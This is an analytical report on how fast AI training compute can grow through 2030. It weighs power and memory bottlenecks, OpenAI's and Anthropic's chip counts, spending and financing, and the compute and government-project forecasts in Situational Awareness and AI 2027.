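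The IEA counts 93 purpose-built AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Their combined capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when they are complete, an average of a little over 500 MW per site. Campuses of several gigawatts are planned, but they will be exceptional, and a 6 GW run would probably still have to use several sites.

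Grid connections have become the main difficulty. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can support at peak demand, and the IEA does not expect all of it to be built. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (*Works in Progress*, 2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them, which is consistent with the IEA's figures. A government that paid only for generation would therefore leave the harder problem of grid connections unsolved.

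Some developers try to avoid the grid by burning gas on site. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that such plants could power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. But a data centre without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 findings. The wait for a gas turbine is now about five years.

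| Input | Time needed, Epoch AI in 2024 | Time needed, 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power | under 2 years to build a plant | about 5 years for a turbine |
| Transformers | up to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Transmission lines | about 10 years | 3 to 5 times longer than a renewable power plant |

Epoch AI allowed three to five years for new power supply, which was reasonable in 2024. A developer that orders a turbine at the end of 2026 will receive it around the end of 2031, too late for a run in 2030. Solar farms with batteries are faster, but they cost more up front and need a lot of land.

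The IEA's projections also show that extra money has achieved little in the short term. Companies' investment had soared, but in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) the IEA kept its central outlook for data centres' electricity demand in 2030 close to the one it had published a year earlier, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. By November it expected 1,000 terawatt-hours, compared with 950 in its special report earlier in the year.

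### Which limit binds now

In late 2026, chips limit the growth of AI compute more than power does, and memory is the scarcest part of the chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and high-bandwidth memory became the main constraint. All three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027, and the IEA expects it to last at least that long.

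Advanced logic, the silicon that does the calculating, may be the next constraint. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, already lists TSMC's newest large-scale manufacturing process, N3, among the tightest constraints. SemiAnalysis writes that the large cloud companies would spend even more if enough silicon were available.

Sources disagree about whether chips are the main limit. Tom's Hardware describes power grids as the real bottleneck, and the IEA names power equipment alongside packaging and memory. Much of the disagreement is about timing and place. A memory shortage reduces the number of chips that anyone can install in 2027, while a missing transmission line affects one region. Developers can often build elsewhere, but good sites run out as total capacity grows. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than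 most people thought, a change from its 2024 ranking. Power could well become the main limit again by 2029 or 2030 if memory makers catch up and the waits for turbines and grid connections stay as long as they are now.

A government that wanted a larger run in 2027 or 2028 would therefore gain little from faster permits or emergency powers over electricity. A large chip budget would not help much either, because the government would mostly be outbidding other AI developers. Epoch AI found that the four biggest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025. They used only about 12% of the logic, and most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment, so there is still logic capacity to divert to AI. But extra logic is of no use without memory to go with it. Memory makers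 can convert lines that produce ordinary memory, as they did in 2024, but that leaves less ordinary memory for everyone else who needs it.

Governments have more ways to increase the size of a run in 2030. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, so support given now could increase output from around the end of 2028. A new factory takes four to five years, so it would barely be ready in time. Faster grid connections would also begin to matter by then, if the government starts work on them before the memory shortage ends.

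## OpenAI and Anthropic: projecting from company spending and capacity

While chips are scarce, the size of the largest training run depends on which developers get them. Outsiders now know enough about the electricity, bills and contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate how many chips each company uses and how many more it has ordered. These estimates are the starting point for a baseline projection without government investment. Estimating how many of its chips a company would use for a single run is much less certain.

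### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI disclosed that its data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of server and networking power. A GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but is as fast as 2.53 H100s.

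H100: 1,000,000 watts ÷ 1,450 ≈ 690 H100e per megawatt

GB200: 1,000,000 watts ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e per megawatt

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, OpenAI had about three H100-generation chips for every two Blackwells by the end of 2025. That mix averages 945 H100e per megawatt.

1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model, which also includes some older chips and the uncertainty in each input, gives 1.74 million. For the two earlier years, Epoch AI estimates 103,000 and 386,000. OpenAI's computing speed therefore roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical power tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

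OpenAI's cloud bill provides a check on the capacity estimates based on power. The company rents nearly all its computing and reportedly paid $6.8 billion for it in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If the bill grew smoothly, it was running at about $24 billion a year by December 2025. Epoch AI's estimate from spending is 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of about $1.70 an hour per H100e. That is slightly more than the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year contracts in August 2025. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI relies on the power figures because they need fewer assumptions. Neither method counts the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

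### The five largest developers

Epoch AI published estimates for five American developers in September 2026. They cover the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | a guessed share of Google's chips |
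| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | a guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | its known data centres |

Only OpenAI's range is based on the company's own account of its total capacity. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned, assumes that 69% were working, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, but some of that half also runs DeepMind's models. Epoch AI says the split involves a lot of guesswork.

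The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. That seems high given that Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's. The timing of Anthropic's growth and its choice of chips could explain the difference. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Epoch AI can also account for a large part of the total directly, since it estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e.

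The five developers together used between 38% and 51% of the world's working chips, depending on how long installation takes. Forecasters who update the table will count some chips twice if they credit SpaceXAI with everything it owns and Anthropic with everything it rents. Heffernan reports in *SpaceX* that SpaceXAI's parent company had 1.4 GW of AI computing in June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. Anthropic rents all of the parent company's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and Google has agreed to rent 110,000 of the parent company's chips.

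### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan to buy

OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In an October podcast, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of building and running one gigawatt of computing capacity for five years at $70 billion, or $14 billion a year. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised his remarks in *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 compute spending also works out at about $14 billion per gigawatt.

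$50 billion ÷ $14 billion ≈ 3.6 GW on average during 2026

If OpenAI starts 2026 with 1.9 GW and averages 3.6 GW over the year, it will finish with between 5 and 6 GW. Outside analysts had forecast the same range, according to Epoch AI. If all the new chips are Blackwells, OpenAI will end the year with roughly 6 million H100e. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing speed to quadruple again, which would bring the total to 7 million.

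OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* adds that the company told investors it would have 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI has also leased a planned 10 GW campus in Ohio (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. By July the target was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though Stan warns that the second figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. At Altman's rate, $856 billion pays for an average of 12 GW over the five years. Growing steadily from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would mean averaging about 15 GW over the same five years, which would cost around $1.06 trillion.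 OpenAI must therefore raise more money, build capacity at a lower cost per gigawatt, or build less than it has told investors.

Anthropic's figures are more recent because the company is preparing to go public and had to file a prospectus, known as an S-1. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it spent about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, not far below OpenAI's average for 2026.

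However, Anthropic probably got fewer chips per dollar than OpenAI. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of capacity secured through short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The rent for Colossus 1 gives an idea of the premium. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for about 300,000 H100e and an unstated part of a second site, or as much as $5.70 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic had paid $1.70 per H100e-hour for everything, $10 billion would have rented 2.7 million H100e for the quarter. If it spent half the money at $5.70, the total would be 1.7 million. Anthropic's cheaper chips from Amazon and Google would raise that figure. Even so, the spending looks low for a company that some analysts expected to have 5 to 6 GW by the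 end of the year, unless a lot of capacity arrives in the last few months.

In December 2026, SpaceXAI is due to deliver the full capacity that Anthropic has ordered, at about $3.1 billion a month. The contracts named in Anthropic's S-1 add up to roughly $800 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the amended filing puts total commitments at $895.4 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. At Altman's rate, that would support about 7 GW, close to the 7 to 8 GW that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have by the end of 2027. Broadcom, which co-designs Google's AI chips, told investors in September to expect demand from Anthropic of 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026).

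Some of these plans are firmer than others. Anthropic cannot cancel its $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom unless Broadcom defaults, but from early 2027 it can leave the SpaceXAI deal, worth up to $120 billion, with 90 days' notice. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that Altman has warned that several chipmakers are counting on the same orders from the same few customers. Adding up suppliers' announcements will therefore give too high a total.

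### Whether they can pay

Both companies have ordered far more than they earn. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme, almost none of which Anthropic borrowed itself.

About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can have the equipment sold if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The interest rate is 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. The difference overstates the guarantee's value,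 because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity, and Google covers part of the loss on these if the tenant fails to pay rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and revenue supports this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

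The case is less reassuring for later years. The lenders behind the first deal want to finance more than 20 GW in the same way by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, that would take about $700 billion, and if Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it would be backing $600 billion of other companies' debt. The large cloud companies are also less able to help than they were. Their capital expenditure is growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, so spending was due to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A study by the newspaper Nikkei, reported in Fortune (2026), found that US technology giants have $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations, more than the debt on their balance sheets.

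This spending also depends on sales. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its spending commitments. If growth keeps slowing, lenders could become cautious just when the largest bills are due.

A government that guaranteed loans to AI developers would be doing what Broadcom and Google already do. While private guarantors are willing, most of the computing would be built anyway, so a public guarantee would add little. It would add much more in a year when private lenders had pulled back.

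### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry only by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI found in *Data Insights* for October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or 2.5x growth a year.

The world's stock of chips tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so suppliers must have sold about 13 million that year. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, they will add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027:

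End of 2026: 20 + 33 ≈ 53 million H100e

End of 2027: 53 + 83 ≈ 137 million H100e

The stock therefore grows 2.7x in 2026 and 2.6x in 2027, a little more slowly than before. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In the most recent figures from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e.

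If about three months' sales are still waiting to be installed, 42 million H100e will be working at the end of 2026. OpenAI's 6 to 7 million would be 14 to 17% of that total, up from 11% a year earlier under the same assumption.

Josh You of Epoch AI argues that this kind of gain can last only a few years. In You's example of two developers that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x a year against the world's 3x, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 annually. After *t* years it is

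**share = 20% × (4/3)^*t***

It doubles in about two and a half years. If the world's stock instead grows 2.5x a year, in line with the October figure for sales, the multiplier becomes 1.6 and the spare share runs out much sooner.

| Years from the start | World stock grows 3x a year | World stock grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | none left to take |
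| 5 | 84% | none left to take |

In practice, the two developers would find it harder to get more chips long before they had all of the world's supply. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and need many of them for advertising and recommendations, and other developers also bid for supply. You notes that the spare share will run out sooner if the top four or five developers all grow at this pace.

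Once leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry. You calculates that for compute to keep growing fourfold a year, capital expenditure would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP. If compute per dollar improves by 35 to 49% a year, spending must grow 2.7x to 3x to buy four times as much compute. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029, around a quarter of today's US economy. You considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Public spending of 1% of GDP would cover a small part of the increase.

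Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips themselves would improve, so You does not predict a sudden stop.

OpenAI's plans suggest that the slowdown will come early. If "low double-digit" means 12 GW at the end of 2027, as You supposes, its power will roughly double that year after nearly tripling in 2026. With chips becoming 28% more efficient each year, its computing speed would grow about 2.7x in 2027, barely faster than the world's. Going from 12 GW to 30 GW over the next three years, with the same efficiency gains, would slow that growth to 1.7x a year. On these figures, OpenAI stops gaining share of the world's computing after 2026 and later loses some, but it raised its budget by 43% in five months and may well raise its capacity plans too. Anthropic has more room to grow, since it started from a smaller base and much of the capacity it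 has ordered arrives from 2027 onwards.

### From a company's chips to one run

Most of this compute will not go into a large training run. Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its compute spending to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, compared with about half at OpenAI in 2025. But most research compute goes to experiments, and final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

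Developers also have reasons to grow their largest run more slowly than their number of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing on its release in February 2025, after reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for ever larger runs. According to its subtitle, the race to scale up is not over. Either way, a developer with four times as many chips can run four times as many experiments instead of making its largest run four times as large.

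Nobody outside the companies can check what they chose, because compute figures are missing most often for closed systems, where the largest runs are likely to be. In Costa's audit, 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute figure, while all 35 systems whose developers had released the model had one. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random, since disclosure depends on the developer, the type of release and the year. The trend of 5x a year in frontier training compute is therefore based on little information about closed models after early 2025.

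Two informal estimates on the forum LessWrong try to fill the gap. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos and another 2026 model, code-named Spud, at about 1e27 FLOP each. The calculation assumes a 300 MW cluster, which can do 4e20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, running for three months at 40% utilization:

4e20 × 0.4 × 7,900,000 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same 1.3e27 for 2026 and projects 2e28 for 2028. Neither developer has confirmed the size of its cluster, so these figures are estimates of what would have been reasonable with the power available in late 2025.

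The capacity of the largest data centres sets a rough ceiling for a training run at one site. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that the leading site could complete over 20 such runs each month. It also estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would more than double this by the end of 2026. At 40 runs a month, a site would perform 2.6e27 FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. A developer could exceed this by connecting several sites.

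### A baseline for late 2026

The largest known training run is still that of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts the growth trend for the largest runs at 4x to 6x a year. If that trend has held since Grok 4's release, the largest run would reach 3.6e27 to 6.4e27 FLOP by December 2026.

OpenAI's chips lead to a similar but wider range. The company had around 3.5 million H100e on average during 2026. Past spending suggests that final runs for all its models take the equivalent of 18 to 41% of its chips for 100 days. If the largest run accounts for half of that, it uses between 315,000 and 720,000 H100e:

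315,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.1e27 FLOP

720,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5e27 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers would double both figures.

| Method | Largest run by the end of 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| No run larger than Grok 4 | 5e26 |
| Forum estimates for 2026 models | 1e27 to 1.3e27 |
| OpenAI's chips and past habits | 1.1e27 to 5e27 |
| Largest single data centre for 100 days | 2.6e27 to 5.3e27 |
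| Trend of 4x to 6x a year from Grok 4 | 3.6e27 to 6.4e27 |

A reasonable baseline is 2e27 FLOP, about 100 times GPT-4, with a range from 5e26 to 8e27. The central figure is below the trend because the trend rests on so few recent observations and developers have been putting so much of their compute into experiments. The range is a judgement, with no exact probability attached. The lower end is firmer because Grok 4 already exists, although even a well-documented estimate can be wrong by a factor of three. To reach the upper end, a developer would have to put an unusually large share of its chips into one run.

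The size of the largest run in 2030 depends on whether the baseline grows with OpenAI's compute or with global chip sales. OpenAI plans to increase its power capacity from about 5.6 GW at the end of 2026 to 30 GW four years later, a 5.4-fold increase. If its chips become 28% more efficient each year, they will do 2.7 times as much computation per watt by then. A run that uses the same share of the company's compute for the same length of time would grow about 14-fold, to roughly 3e28 FLOP. If the run instead grew 2.5x a year, in line with global chip sales, it would reach 8e28 FLOP. Both are well below the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered physically possible.

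## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: company growth followed by government control

The company baseline for 2030, about 3e28 to 8e28 FLOP, assumes governments stay out. Two widely read scenarios also start from company growth but have governments step in later. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes companies building ever larger clusters until the US government takes charge, some time between 2026 and 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story in which China pools its companies' computing in 2026 and, in one of two endings, the US President does the same in late 2027. Both works give enough numbers to separate what companies build from what the state adds.

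### The trillion-dollar cluster

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which had about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. He counts these as 10,000 H100e. He then projects that the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years, or 3.2x a year, roughly the past growth rate of training compute. The last column of the table, which we added to his figures, shows how much computation each cluster could do in 100 days at 40% utilization.

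| Year | H100e | Cost | Power | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 3.5e25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 3.5e26 |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 3.5e27 |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.5e28 |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 3.5e29 |

The run in the last row is at least four times the company baseline and larger than the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered physically possible by 2030.

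Aschenbrenner counts the cost of building a cluster, not of renting it for a few months, because a developer also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He gets $1 trillion by assuming that compute per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Eight years at that rate give less than half as much:

$500 million × 10,000 ÷ 1.35^8 ≈ $450 billion

He expects that developers will have to build their own power stations, which would close some of the gap. He describes all these figures as rough.

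The 100 GW figure is harder to defend because Aschenbrenner allows 1 kilowatt per H100e in every year, which assumes that chips never become more efficient. OpenAI now aims for 30 GW by 2030. If its chips' performance per watt improves by 28% each year, 30 GW would support roughly 90 million H100e, close to the size of the trillion-dollar cluster at less than a third of the power. However, OpenAI would use those chips for all its work, not just one training run.

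*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates the growth of actual clusters and projects a much smaller machine for 2030, with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and 9 GW of power. That is $22 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion in Aschenbrenner's last row. At the higher price, $1 trillion would buy 45 GW.

### How companies would pay for it

Aschenbrenner expects total spending on AI to grow more slowly than the largest cluster, doubling each year.

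| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100e) | Power, relative to US electricity output | Share of TSMC's leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1 to 2% | 5 to 10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times 2024 capacity |

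In this forecast, companies provide the money as long as each round of spending earns enough to justify the next. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in the six months to February 2024, reaching $2 billion. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from that growth and projected that a large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. To check whether customers would pay that much, he noted that Microsoft Office has about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would earn $140 billion a year.

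His date was slightly early even on his own assumptions, since growing from $10 billion in early 2025 to $100 billion takes 20 months at that pace. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion in August 2026, so the total was about right, although it took two companies to reach it.

Carey and Cotra used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate the most that anyone would spend. Aschenbrenner calls the programs' peak spending of 0.4% of GDP surprisingly small and looks to larger precedents. Private investors in British railways spent a total of about 40% of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, equivalent to $11 trillion in the US today. During the Second World War, the US government borrowed more than 60% of GDP, equivalent to over $17 trillion today. The railways are the better precedent for a company-led boom because railway investors also expected to recover their money from customers.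 Wartime borrowing shows how much a state can raise when it believes its survival is at stake.

Even so, $8 trillion a year is more than a quarter of the US economy. Like Josh You's similar figure for 2029, it is plausible only if AI has already transformed the economy.

He thought that power would be the main physical constraint and that natural gas could remove it. He estimated that the 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of power plants. By his figures, 40 drilling rigs could complete the wells in under a year, and the plants would take about two years to build. He recognised that turbines would be harder to get than gas. The wait for a turbine is now about five years, so his two-year schedule no longer works for anyone who has not already ordered one.

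Aschenbrenner expected TSMC to need dozens of new chip factories at $20 billion each, with memory and packaging bringing the total above $1 trillion. He named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the near-term constraints on chip supply, and in late 2026 memory is the constraint.

### What Washington would add

None of this growth depends on the government. In the chapter on clusters, Aschenbrenner mentions state involvement in the largest one only in passing: "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." He puts the 2030 cluster on the same straight line as the earlier ones. The public adjustment is 1x if companies could have built that cluster alone, and 10x if they would have stopped at the 2028 cluster. Aschenbrenner does not say which he expects, so his trillion-dollar cluster is weak evidence for any particular multiplier.

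Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* describes a scenario in which officials ask, around 2026 or 2027, whether the US needs a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). By then, AI has begun to earn large sums and a demonstration of its abilities has frightened people. The project is under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the government, rather than literal nationalization.

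In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the state pools resources, adds money and speeds up construction, but he does not estimate the effect of any of these. Much of the faster construction would not require a government project, because he blames slow building on environmental reviews, utility regulation and transmission line permits. Congress could change these rules while leaving the clusters in private hands.

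Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he argues that startups cannot keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing their models, that a private chief executive should not command a decisive weapon, and that competing laboratories will neglect safety. These reasons have little to do with compute, and a merged project could even delay the largest training run. He wants the US to be able to use part of its lead to improve safety, and gives the example of officials deciding whether to hold back the next run for three months. If compute grows 4x a year, a three-month delay reduces the compute available at a given date by a factor of 1.4.

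His two historical comparisons also imply different timing. In March 2020 Congress approved emergency spending worth over 10% of GDP within weeks of recognising the pandemic. The atomic bomb project started much more slowly. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, an official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. A project that started that slowly in 2027 would reach full scale in 2029, too late to pay for a chip factory that could supply a run in 2030.

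### Whether such a project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable and says he is predicting it, not recommending it. Some critics accepted his view of how fast AI would advance but rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that every tank and missile factory needs electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Steel, explosives and computing also spread mainly through private industry, with the armed forces as customers. A military usually protects its advantage by keeping the last few steps of production secret. If AI is a general input like electricity, a government can guard its own data, tools and plans and leave the data centres to companies.

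The argument depends on how much work a model needs after training before it has military value. A model that needs months of adaptation resembles electricity, while one that can plan and carry out an attack as soon as training ends is closer to a finished weapon, and a government would want to control the place that produces it. A $100 billion cluster is also hard for a rival to copy, like a uranium enrichment plant, which gives the state both a reason to step in and a convenient place to do so. Aschenbrenner expects AI to become that kind of weapon, so his prediction of government control is no more reliable than his forecast of AI capabilities.

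Whether the state would add computing power of its own matters more for forecasting the largest run. A government can vet a company's staff, guard its buildings and demand a say in its decisions without buying any chips. It also has legal means of forcing companies to cooperate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials. During a contract dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the act.

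*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also cites official interest in a larger project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. But in December 2026 the leading laboratories are still separate companies, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essays, finds his date-specific forecasts more convincing for computing and energy than for politics. It notes that governments have loosened export controls and approved commercial deals where he expected them to tighten security. His forecast window runs until 2028, so he could still be right, but a forecaster should not include the project in the baseline.

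### Dean's chain from chips to training runs

*AI 2027* has a more detailed compute forecast, in a supplement by Dean, who co-wrote the scenario. The forecast starts with the world's stock of chips and narrows to the compute for a single training run.

In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double each year, then reduced that rate by a factor of 1.2 because the newer parts are harder to make. Silicon wafers would become a limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would fall to about 1.25x a year. That limit seems to be arriving early, since SemiAnalysis already counts TSMC's N3 process among the tightest constraints.

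The leading company's share of the stock rises from 5–10% to 15–20%, as investors back the leaders and smaller buyers lose out. Together, the two trends make the leader's compute grow 3.4x a year. The company uses about 40% of its compute for training until 2026, then reduces that to 20% by the end of 2027 because it moves compute into experiments that its AI systems design and run.

| Model in the scenario | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Leader's share | Fraction used for training | Compute (FLOP) |
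|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 1e28 more |

For Agent-2, the leader has 1.9 million H100e in use for a full year at 30% utilization:

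38 million × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100e

1.9 million × 1e15 × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.8e28 FLOP

Dean rounds this to 2e28. The last two rows show further training on top of Agent-2, because Dean expects no large new run from scratch in 2027. Compute grows about 5x a year from Agent-0 to Agent-2, the same as the historical trend. The government contributes to none of these runs.

### China pools its computing

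In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100e, twice as much as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it has added, Huawei made 800,000, smugglers brought in 450,000 and the rest were imported legally. China's leader then starts to nationalize AI research. The country's developers join a collective under a fictional company called DeepCent, and the state builds a huge data centre for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

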